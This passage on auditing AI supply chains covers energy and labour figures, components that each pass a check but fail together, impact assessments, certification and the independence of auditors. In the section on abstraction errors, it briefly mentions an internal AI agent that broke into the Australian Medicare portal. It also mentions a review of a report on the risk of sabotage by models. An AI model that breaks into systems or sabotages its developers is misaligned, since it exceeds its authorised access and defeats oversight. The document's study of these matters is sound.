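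Scoring 1,500 CVs at 0.24 watt-hours each would take 0.36 kilowatt-hours, enough to boil a kettle three or four times. A CV is probably longer than the median prompt, so the real figure could be several times higher, but it would still be small. This estimate excludes the energy used to train the model. To assign each CV a share of the training energy, an auditor would have to divide it by the number of times the model is used over its lifetime, which nobody knows until the supplier retires it.

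The vendor cannot measure any of this itself, and suppliers disclose little. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 10 of 13 companies disclosed no key information about their environmental impact. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, but this documentation is for regulators rather than customers.

### Measuring labour

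The best-known figures on people who do small online tasks, such as labelling data, come from a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Whittaker and colleagues cite its survey of 3,500 workers in 75 countries, which found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage. As with energy, the result depends on what is counted. The workers averaged $4.43 an hour for paid tasks, but only $3.31 once the ILO included unpaid work such as looking for tasks. A labelling company that reports only the first figure could appear to meet a $4 minimum wage even though its workers earn less than that when all their working time is counted.

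More recent evidence mostly comes from interviews. In 2025 the labour-rights group Equidem published a study of 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines that documented more than 60 cases of serious harm to their mental health. Such interviews show that the harm occurs but not how common it is, because the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. An auditor could learn more from payroll records, a random sample of workers, and interviews without managers present.

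Labellers' working conditions and instructions can also affect the product. If the labelling company pays by the task, workers have a reason to rush. If it tells them to prefer answers that criticise gaps in a CV, the model may learn to mark down people who took time off to raise children. An auditor looking for the cause of a bias should therefore read the labelling instructions.

Companies have little obligation to collect any of this for their customers. None of the G7's 50 elements specifically covers energy use or working conditions. CycloneDX and SPDX both have fields for a model's energy consumption, so companies can already record it in either format.

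### How safe parts make an unsafe whole

A service could fail even if the supplier of every component provided a good audit report. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate systems may not hold for the combined system, partly because each supplier may have tested against different threats.

For example, the invented vendor's filter for suspicious files accepts 90% of CVs from group A and 76.5% from group B, an impact ratio of 0.85. The language model then shortlists 40% of the remaining applicants from group A and 34% of those from group B, again a ratio of 0.85. Each step passes the four-fifths rule. But with 1,000 applicants in each group, the service shortlists 360 people from group A and 260 from group B, an overall ratio of 0.72, which fails the rule.

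Two parts can also work as their makers intended and still produce errors when combined. Suppose the PDF extractor leaves a blank when it cannot read a date, as documented in its manual, and the language model treats a blank as a period without work. Anyone who writes dates in an unusual format then appears to have a career break. Neither supplier would find this fault by testing its own product, because it comes from how the two interact.

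Aircraft makers have audited such connections since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, mainly to failures of this kind. Boeing had updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors.

To find out whether AI auditors do anything similar, Davis and colleagues collected 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers. Only 58 of the rest described audits that examined how a system's parts interact with each other or their surroundings. Of these, 65.5% proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, so there is little evidence of how well such audits work. Only 12.1% concerned hiring. The search ended in November 2024 and concentrated on academic databases, so it missed recent work and probably many audits by companies.

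The review distinguishes three kinds of connection: those between the components of one system, those between a system and the people or organisations around it, and those between two AI systems. Connections between two AI systems, such as the one between the bought model and the screening service, received the least attention. The audits usually assessed the model and the finished product separately, and the model's supplier rarely worked with the company using it. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, which the review links to difficulty in getting access. Some audits presented as examining a system measured only its model. Only 10.3% checked whether components were compatible, and 6.9% checked whether it was clear who had authority over decisions.

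### How far to trace the chain

A complete account of a supply chain can take a great deal of work. The chip maker Intel, which has more than 19,000 suppliers, needed over four years to establish that one metal in its processors, tantalum, did not come from the Congo. Software changes faster than hardware, and CISA acknowledges that producing a new bill of materials for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient.

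Suppliers also have legitimate secrets. A list of datasets could help a competitor copy a model, and a detailed list of software could help an attacker. The AI Now Institute argued that companies selling AI to governments should waive trade secrecy whenever it prevents a full audit. This is reasonable for systems that decide on benefits or bail, because people need to be able to contest those decisions. For private customers, a supplier could publish the names and versions of the main components and show the rest to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The supplier would have to state publicly what it had withheld, and the auditor's report would have to identify any conclusion that depended on the withheld information.

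An auditor can save money by following each branch of the supply chain only while new information could change the finding. To find out whether the screening service is biased, the auditor needs to test the complete service. To find the cause, the auditor may have to examine the model's training data and the instructions to the labellers, but does not need to visit the data centre. By the same rule, the auditor would check the labellers' pay or the electricity bill only if a customer, a regulator or the auditor had included them in the audit criteria.

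## Social impact statements

Somebody has to decide which effects on people an audit should cover, preferably before the system affects anyone. A social impact statement is a document in which the makers of a system state its expected effects on people, who is responsible, and how they will prevent and correct harm. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) proposed one for automated decisions. Its 13 authors, most of them university computer scientists, wrote it for a research community called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. They rejected the excuse that "the algorithm did it", starting from the premise that a person is always ultimately responsible for what an algorithm decides.

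Supplier documentation such as a FactSheet mainly helps customers. A social impact statement is partly for people who are not customers, such as the applicants in the invented example, whose CVs the service screens.

### Five principles and three reviews

The statement consists of answers to questions about five principles. For each principle, Diakopoulos and colleagues also suggest some first steps.

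| Principle | What it requires | One of the questions | One of the first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A public way to seek redress, and a person inside the company who must put problems right promptly | Who has the power to change the system at each stage? | Plan how to retire the system |
| Explainability | Explanations of decisions and data in non-technical language | How much can the makers disclose about their data sources? | Let people see and correct the data stored about them |
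| Accuracy | A record of the sources of error and uncertainty | What is the realistic worst case? | Check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate |
| Auditability | Enough information and access for outsiders to examine the system | Can the public audit the system, or only a designated third party? | Write terms of service that allow automated audits by researchers |
| Fairness | No discriminatory or unjust effects on different groups | Which groups could the system help or hurt? | Calculate each type of error for each group |

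The makers answer the questions at the design stage, then review their answers at least twice, before and after launch. They publish the statement at launch.

Suppose the vendor of the invented screening service is still designing it. One question about responsibility is "Who is responsible if users are harmed by this product?" The vendor might draft this answer:

> Our head of product is responsible for harm to applicants as well as to employers. Every rejection email will include an address for complaints. The head of product will answer each complaint within ten working days, and can have a recruiter reread the CV, change our instructions to the language model, or suspend the service. The employer remains responsible for whom it hires.

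The vendor had to add job applicants itself because the service's users are employers. A vendor that took the question literally could leave out the applicants, who are most at risk.

For the question about which groups the service could help or hurt, the draft might be:

> We do not yet know whether the model gives lower scores to applicants with minority names, or to people who took long breaks to raise children or recover from an illness. Before launch we will test 500 pairs of CVs for each. We will not launch if either average gap in scores is above one point.

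The review before launch would then include the result of the first test, a four-point gap between names. The vendor would have to fix the service, delay the launch, or publish a statement showing that it had broken its own rule. The review after launch has no fixed date. If the vendor did it only in February, it would miss the new language model in March.

The proposal almost certainly dates from 2016, but publications give different dates because the document itself has none. A first version of the principles appears in a report by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues on a July 2016 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. Two of its seven principles, on privacy and the ethics of experiments on people, were later dropped because other guidance covered them well. Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented the remaining five in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* on 17 November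 2016. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, also dates the statement to 2016, though one of his footnotes gives 2018.

Social impact statements are voluntary. Before they were proposed, Diakopoulos (2016) wrote in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that he did not expect organisations to volunteer information that would seriously damage their image, and he suggested regulations to compel disclosure or at least routine audits. The OECD lists the statement in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI but records no examples of its use. This fits Diakopoulos's expectation, but it is weak evidence because the catalogue relies on users to report their experience.

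### The environmental model

The idea of a social impact statement comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Later proposals imitated its procedure, in which an agency published a draft environmental impact statement, took public comments, and answered them in a final version. The agency also had to examine reasonable alternatives. As Selbst explains, the law also covered private projects that needed federal money or a permit.

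Early environmental impact statements often neglected social effects. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* recounts that Inuit leaders feared a pipeline project and its influx of construction workers would alter their way of life. The project's statement covered ecological effects but did not fully examine this concern. Specialists developed social impact assessment to fill such gaps, and the 2016 proposal applied it to algorithms.

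In this tradition, a project's impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, or with an alternative. Suppose the employer's own recruiters used to score applicants with minority names six points too low, and the service scores them four points too low. The service is an improvement, but it still harms an applicant who misses the shortlist by two points because of it. A good statement would report both the two-point improvement and the remaining four-point gap.

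The 2016 proposal leaves out two useful parts of the environmental procedure. It suggests considering other data sources and simpler models, but not the alternative of leaving the decision to people. It also calls for publishing the statement only at launch, when public comments can no longer easily change the design.

The environmental law has a weakness that policies modeled on it may share. The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that the law's requirements were essentially procedural, so an agency could proceed with a damaging project once it had properly described the damage. Critics also complained that the statements were too long, some of them over a thousand pages.

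### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, proposes adapting environmental impact assessments to public agencies that use automated decisions. An agency would assess a system and publish the result before buying it. The public could comment, outside researchers could examine the system, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. Vendors would have to disclose more because agencies would need their information.

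Canada has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire for automated decision systems since April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The decisions can be as serious as whether refugees may work or whether people must separate from their spouses or children.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk points form the raw score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise the raw score counts in full. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) goes up to 25%, level II (moderate) up to 50%, level III (high) up to 75%, and level IV (very high) covers everything above that.

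Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 91, or 54%. A single mitigation point can then change its level:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 79% | 81% |
| Deduction from the raw score | None | 15% |
| Final score | 91 (54%) | 77.35 (46%) |
| Level | III | II |

The deduction affects the level only when the raw score is slightly above a boundary. For example, it moves a system from level III to level II if the raw score is between 51% and about 58%, but not if it is 60%. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for expert review and for human involvement in decisions.

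It would be more sensible to publish both scores and base the requirements on the raw one, before the deduction. The levels are meant to match safeguards to the seriousness of the decision, and an audit trail or a privacy plan doesn't make losing a work permit any less serious. A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points and full marks for everything else come to 87%. The case for the deduction is that without it, a carefully designed project would get the same level as a careless one with the same purpose, and departments would have less reason to add safeguards early.

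The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. If the department in the example did not know the answers to risk questions worth seven points, its raw score would fall from 91 to 84, just under 50%, and the system would drop to level II. Departments that buy systems from vendors are especially likely to lack such answers.

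Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must publish the final results online in English and French, then review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### The European assessment and the ISO standard

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use AI systems, rather than the systems' makers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance. The Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, so a public hospital that bought the service in the invented example would need an assessment, but the employer in that example would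 not if it were an ordinary private company.

The organisation has to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It also has to explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed this duty, along with most others for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomes the survival of the assessment. But organisations may now refer to their data protection assessments for parts of it, which EDRi worries could become a shortcut. For example, an employer might explain at length who can open applicants' CVs but never mention how the system affects people with career breaks.

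ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It can help those that already run an AI management system to carry out the assessments that system requires.

| | Who acts | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social impact statement | The makers of an algorithm, voluntarily | At design, before launch and after launch | The statement, from launch |
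| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments, compulsorily | At the start of design, before production, then on a schedule and after changes | The final results |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems, compulsorily from December 2027 | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | A summary, if the user is a public authority, with exceptions for areas such as policing |
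| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Throughout the system's life | Whatever the organisation chooses to publish |

None of these would force a private vendor to tell applicants how its service might affect them.

### What completed assessments show

There is little evidence about how well completed assessments work. In January 2024, Data & Society noted that few public examples existed. Departments also do not always follow the rules. Selbst cites a 2021 newspaper report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said that the defence department had skirted federal rules on using AI.

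Two of the published Canadian assessments give some idea of what readers can learn. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, gave a system a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, which put it at level II. This level requires the department to consult at least one expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary. But the department wrote that it might keep the system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that manages employment insurance work show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and level I, which requires neither peer review nor public notice. Neither system received the 15% deduction.

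Outsiders may be unable to check the most important answers on a form like the immigration department's, even when every question has been answered. Forms from different years are also hard to compare because the questionnaire and its scoring have changed. It had about 60 questions in 2021 and has 106 now. The World Privacy Forum (2024) traced the changes and reported that the officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress.

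It is even harder to tell whether assessments have changed any projects. A researcher would want to compare the assessment from the design stage with the one from just before production, but departments only have to publish the second. Assessments would do the most good early on, but if a department dropped a harmful feature at that stage because of one, the public might never find out.

The best-known case from a company is discouraging. In 2018 Facebook had a consultancy assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused it of a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, point out that the report listed effects on abstract rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook did remove accounts linked to Myanmar's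 military, including the commander-in-chief's, probably partly because of public pressure, but the harm had already happened.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors measure as a substitute for harms. Environmental assessors, for instance, measure pollutants in water because they cannot easily measure all the illness and lost enjoyment that pollution will cause. The substitute can be wrong, as when regulators permitted levels of lead that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children.

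A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helped officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate by predicting whether somebody would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Both are responses to suspected abuse rather than abuse itself. If neighbours and officials are quicker to suspect poor families, the tool learns to flag those families more readily. An assessor who also used foster placements to measure harm would find the tool accurate and miss the problem.

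Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the assessor's regress. Assessors must know what the harms are to judge whether an assessment covers the right ones, but they usually learn what the harms are by carrying out an assessment. A company that assesses itself can choose where to stop.

Selbst also blames the form of the questions. Suppose a company answers Canada's questionnaire about a discriminatory hiring system and reports that it uses personal data from a single source. A reader would learn almost nothing about the cause of the discrimination. An open question about why the company chose those data would reveal more, and might uncover problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Closed questions can also leave a terrible purpose unchallenged. Selbst's example is *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) in which an algorithm that selects elderly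 people to turn into food is checked for fairness, accountability and transparency.

Companies may also reinterpret the requirement to suit themselves. Selbst draws on research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that companies would rather talk about diversity than discrimination, because diversity is easier to justify in business terms. The screening vendor might similarly treat "harm to applicants" as "risk of lawsuits". If the law gives little protection to people with career breaks, the assessment would then leave them out.

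Selbst nevertheless supports compulsory assessments. He doubts that enforcement alone can make companies consider social effects early, but thinks their records would be valuable even if many companies complied only partly. If 50 vendors explained how they chose their training data, a regulator could learn which choices tended to cause problems and write better rules. Open answers take longer to write and are hard to compare, so Canada could keep its closed questions to set the level and require written reasons only for the answers that matter most.

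Metcalf and colleagues still see a point in assessing impacts. Because any measurement involves choices, they want companies, regulators, independent investigators and the people affected to agree on what an assessment should cover. They also want a body outside the company to have the power to demand changes, so the screening vendor's own ethics committee would not qualify.

### Asking the people affected

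Diakopoulos and colleagues recommend talking to people who know the social context of the system. Metcalf and colleagues go further, treating the people affected as experts and arguing that companies should pay them for their knowledge.

Participation also partly solves the assessor's regress, because comparing lists from two separate groups gives an estimate of how many harms both missed. Suppose the vendor's engineers list 12 possible harms, a panel of recent job applicants working separately lists 15, and six harms appear on both lists. Together they have found 21. The engineers found six of the panel's 15 harms, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all possible harms, the total is 12/0.4 = 30, and about nine are still missing. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults their inspections missed. It assumes that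 the two groups work independently and that every harm is equally easy to think of. In practice, both groups will think of the obvious harms, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The vendor should therefore treat nine as a minimum and look for people who have not yet had a say.

Selbst lists practical obstacles to consulting affected communities. Companies have little experience identifying the people their products affect, and somebody has to decide who may speak for a group. Community organisations often lack the money and the technical or legal knowledge to take part. A single round of comments allows no real discussion, while repeated consultations exhaust people, especially when nothing changes as a result. He notes that none of the proposals had a workable plan for giving communities some power over a system as well as hearing their views.

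In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) explored a cheaper method, asking crowds of ordinary people online to anticipate the effects of algorithmic decisions. A crowd can produce many ideas quickly, but its members may never have been in the situation they are asked to imagine. For the screening service, 20 people who had recently returned to work after a long illness would probably be more useful than 500 who had not.

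### Turning a statement into audit criteria

An auditor can test a statement only if its promises are specific. "We are committed to fairness" gives the auditor nothing to check. The vendor's draft answers give several:

| Promise in the statement | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| The gap between names is at most one point | Run a paired test on the current version of the service |
| The gap for career breaks is at most one point | Run the same test with otherwise identical CVs, with and without a break |
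| Every rejection email gives an address for complaints | Apply through an ordinary account and read the rejections |
| The vendor answers complaints within ten working days | Send test complaints, and compare dates in a sample of real ones |
| The head of product can suspend the service | Ask for a demonstration on a test copy, and for records of past suspensions |

The third test has to involve the employer, because the employer sends the emails. If the emails contain no address, the auditor has found that the vendor promised something it does not control.

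The auditor also needs the statement's earlier drafts, with dates, because if the vendor publishes it only at launch, nobody else can see how it changed. If the design-stage version allowed a gap of one point and the published version allows five, the auditor should ask why. The vendor may have a good reason, but it could also have raised the limit after seeing the result of its own test.

A vendor can pass an audit of its social impact statement by promising little, as it can with its internal policies. Diakopoulos and Friedler wanted companies to publish the criteria of their fairness evaluations as well as the results, which would at least let outsiders object to a lenient limit or a missing group. The auditor can also compare the statement with the complaints the vendor has received. If 12 out of 40 complaints, for example, concern a harm that the statement never mentions, the auditor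 should report this even if the vendor has kept every promise.

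## Certification and the independence of auditors

The employer in the invented example cannot easily check whether the vendor kept every promise in its social impact statement. Few employers could run a paired test themselves or tell whether an auditor had run one properly. Certification is meant to solve this problem. A third party audits the vendor or its product against a published standard and issues a certificate, so that customers do not have to examine the evidence. The certificate is of little use if the standard omits what the customer cares about, or if the certifier would have issued it whatever the audit found.

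### From standard to certificate

A vendor that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, hires a certification body. This body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains the general rules for certifying management systems. Since July 2025 there has also been ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI, such as what the auditors need to know about the technology. The process works like this:

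1. The vendor states which of its activities the certificate should cover.
2. The auditors read its policies and decide whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. They interview staff and sample records to find out whether the vendor does what its policies describe.
4. The vendor corrects any failures to meet the standard. It has to fix serious ones before it can get the certificate, but for minor ones a plan is enough.
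5. Somebody at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit.
7. The certificate expires after three years unless the vendor passes another full audit. The certification body can suspend or withdraw it sooner, for instance if the vendor refuses a visit.

The fifth step is there because auditors who have spent a week with a client's staff may find it hard to fail them.

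Anyone can issue a certificate, so customers also need a reason to trust the certifier. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, examine a certifier's procedures and send assessors to watch its auditors at work. Accreditation covers particular standards, so a certifier accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI. The employer should check which accreditation the vendor's certifier holds.

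### What a certificate leaves out

Because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness, a certificate for it is evidence only of how an organisation manages its AI work. The auditors may never have submitted a CV to the screening service. To prevent confusion, the certification rules forbid a client to put the certifier's mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. The vendor may advertise a certified management system but not a certified recruitment tool, a distinction many buyers will miss.

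An audit of a management system can miss a great deal, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse shows. The company filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required a third party to approve its quality system, and the German company TÜV Rheinland did so. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits, and the implant maker's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after women in dozens of countries had received the implants.

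The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, but they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A laboratory test of a few implants bought from clinics would probably have exposed the fraud much earlier.

### Certifying the product instead

Tests of this kind are central to product certification. In 2021 TÜV AUSTRIA, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, published an audit catalogue with machine-learning researchers at the University of Linz. It covered secure software development, the system's performance, data quality, data protection and ethics. The first version applied only to low-risk systems trained on examples with known correct answers.

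Members of the same group later argued that certifying an AI system's performance requires a precise definition of where people will use the system, a minimum level of performance that reflects the risk, and a statistical test on a random sample from that defined use. A score above the minimum may not be enough. Suppose the screening service must agree with recruiters on at least 80% of applications for office jobs, and the vendor's test found 81% agreement on 1,000 CVs. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 79%, so the test has not shown that the true figure reaches 80%. To show that, the vendor would need 81% agreement on about 4,200 CVs. If the 1,000 CVs were ones the vendor already had, rather than a random sample of applications, the calculation would not be valid.

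A general-purpose language model fits this approach badly because nobody can define everything people will use it for. The screening service fits better, though a certificate for office jobs would not cover warehouse jobs.

*AI Assessment in Practice*, a 2024 symposium paper by Swiss researchers, describes a broader scheme developed with industry. The scheme divides trustworthiness into areas including reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight. Each area has objectives and suggested methods for testing them. The researchers used Jira, a task-tracking program, to link each requirement to its evidence, so that developers could see what to recheck after a change. They tried the scheme on real applications, which shows that people can use it, but not that another certifier would reach the same verdicts or that certified systems do less harm.

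A product certificate, like any product audit, is weak evidence about the product's next version, so an employer would ideally want a management certificate too.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

Many products sold in the EU carry a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that they comply with European law. The AI Act extends the mark to high-risk AI systems, but most providers will assess their own systems. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration and justice among the areas where the Act involves no third party in the assessment.

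Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps for self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system does too. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The vendor of the screening service would therefore have carried out a first-party audit, though an employer who saw the CE mark might assume that an outsider had tested the service. But the vendor is legally responsible for its declaration, which gives it more reason to be careful than a voluntary promise would.

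The main exception is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems can choose between self-assessment and a notified body, which is a certifier that a national authority has approved, but only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body. In the article's original wording, which *Article 43 conformity assessment* quotes, a provider could pick any notified body unless the system was for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or the EU's own institutions, in which case a public authority would do the assessment.

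According to VDE, a German engineering association that also tests and certifies products, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand. The exception makes sense for routine updates, but it also gives providers a reason to describe planned changes vaguely. The screening vendor could write "later versions of the same language model" in its January documents, then argue that the swap in March needed no new assessment.

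The harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act are late. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one that August. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for hiring systems now start in December 2027.

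By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The vendor could use the standard to show that its quality system complies, but no such standard covered the accuracy or data of the screening service. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not help either, since only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity.

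Because of this presumption, the people who write a harmonised standard decide much of what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about their work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders have good reason to want to know who proposed what, because a company that helps draft a lenient test may later have to pass it.

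By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points providers to its voluntary code of practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code calls for companies that sign it to undergo independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they "found no evidence" of a danger even if one spent three weeks trying prompts and the other spent two years with full access to the company. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues want every audit of a frontier AI company to state one of four assurance levels, of which Level 1 is the weakest.

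| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Now |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
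| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; visits at short notice | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

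The levels differ most in how much the auditor trusts the company. At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor gathers direct evidence and can catch sloppy work or a flattering selection of test results, but assumes the company is not deliberately hiding anything. A level 3 audit would expose most concealment. Level 4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty.

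The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives highly uncertain cost guesses of $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit and $1 million or more for a level 2 audit. Its example of an audit that reached level 1 is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and three of the paper's authors work there, so readers may want a second opinion on whether the review reached level 1.

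The scale measures how confident auditors are in their conclusions, not how good the company's safety work is, so an auditor could conclude with level 3 assurance that the work is very poor. A favourable finding at level 1 does not rule out that the company has a more dangerous model the auditors never heard about. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

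### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An audit can also be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditors examine the company's best-known product and miss a riskier system. An audit of OpenAI's public chatbots would have missed the internal agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.
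- Configuration drift: the model stays the same, but the company changes its instructions, filters or tools. The screening vendor could rewrite its instructions the day after an audit and introduce a new bias.
- Safe components in an unsafe assembly: each part passes its own test, but the combination fails, as happened when the invented vendor's filter and language model each passed the four-fifths rule and the service as a whole did not.
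- Boundary mismatch: the company protects its public product well and its internal systems badly. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the safeguards that the auditors praised.

Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company, which is sensible when a company might build something dangerous and never release it. This would be excessive for the screening vendor, whose customers only need to know about one service. The vendor's main risks are configuration drift and faults in how the service is assembled, and testing the live service at intervals catches most of these errors.

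### When the auditee chooses and pays

The company that needs a certificate normally chooses and pays the certifier. Suppose a certifier charges the screening vendor €40,000 a year and hopes to keep it as a client for six years. An auditor who discovers the four-point gap between names and insists on reporting it may put €240,000 at risk. If an ignored fault has only a 5% chance of ever being discovered, the penalty for ignoring it would have to exceed €4.8 million before reporting it made financial sense. Most auditors are more honest than this calculation implies, but the incentive can influence them even if they never lie, because there are always reasons to call a finding minor.

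The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

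The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Judging an AI system also leaves an auditor far more room for interpretation than measuring smoke does, which probably makes a conflict of interest harder to detect.

A company that chooses its own auditor can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an AI system has a fault that each of five competent auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing. A company that hires one of them at random gets a clean report 20% of the time. If it quietly hires all five and publishes the most favourable report, it gets one 67% of the time, because 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Confidential contracts make this possible, and Brundage and colleagues report that contracts for evaluating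 frontier AI are generally confidential. Some developers do not name their evaluators.

Evaluators of frontier models have another reason to be cautious, because they need early access to the next model and the developer can withhold it. Even a non-profit that takes no money from the developer depends on its goodwill for this access.

### Remedies for the conflict of interest

Other industries have tried several remedies, each of which deals with a different part of the problem.

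| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors, and some obvious conflicts | The auditee still chooses and pays |
| An overseer that inspects audits | Careless or dishonest work that nobody would otherwise discover | The overseer needs legal powers and expert staff |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Somebody has to assign them fairly and match their skills to the system |
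| Cooling-off periods | Auditors going easy on a company they have just left or hope to join | Fewer experts are available |
| Payment by someone else | Fear of losing the client's fees | The new payer has interests of its own |

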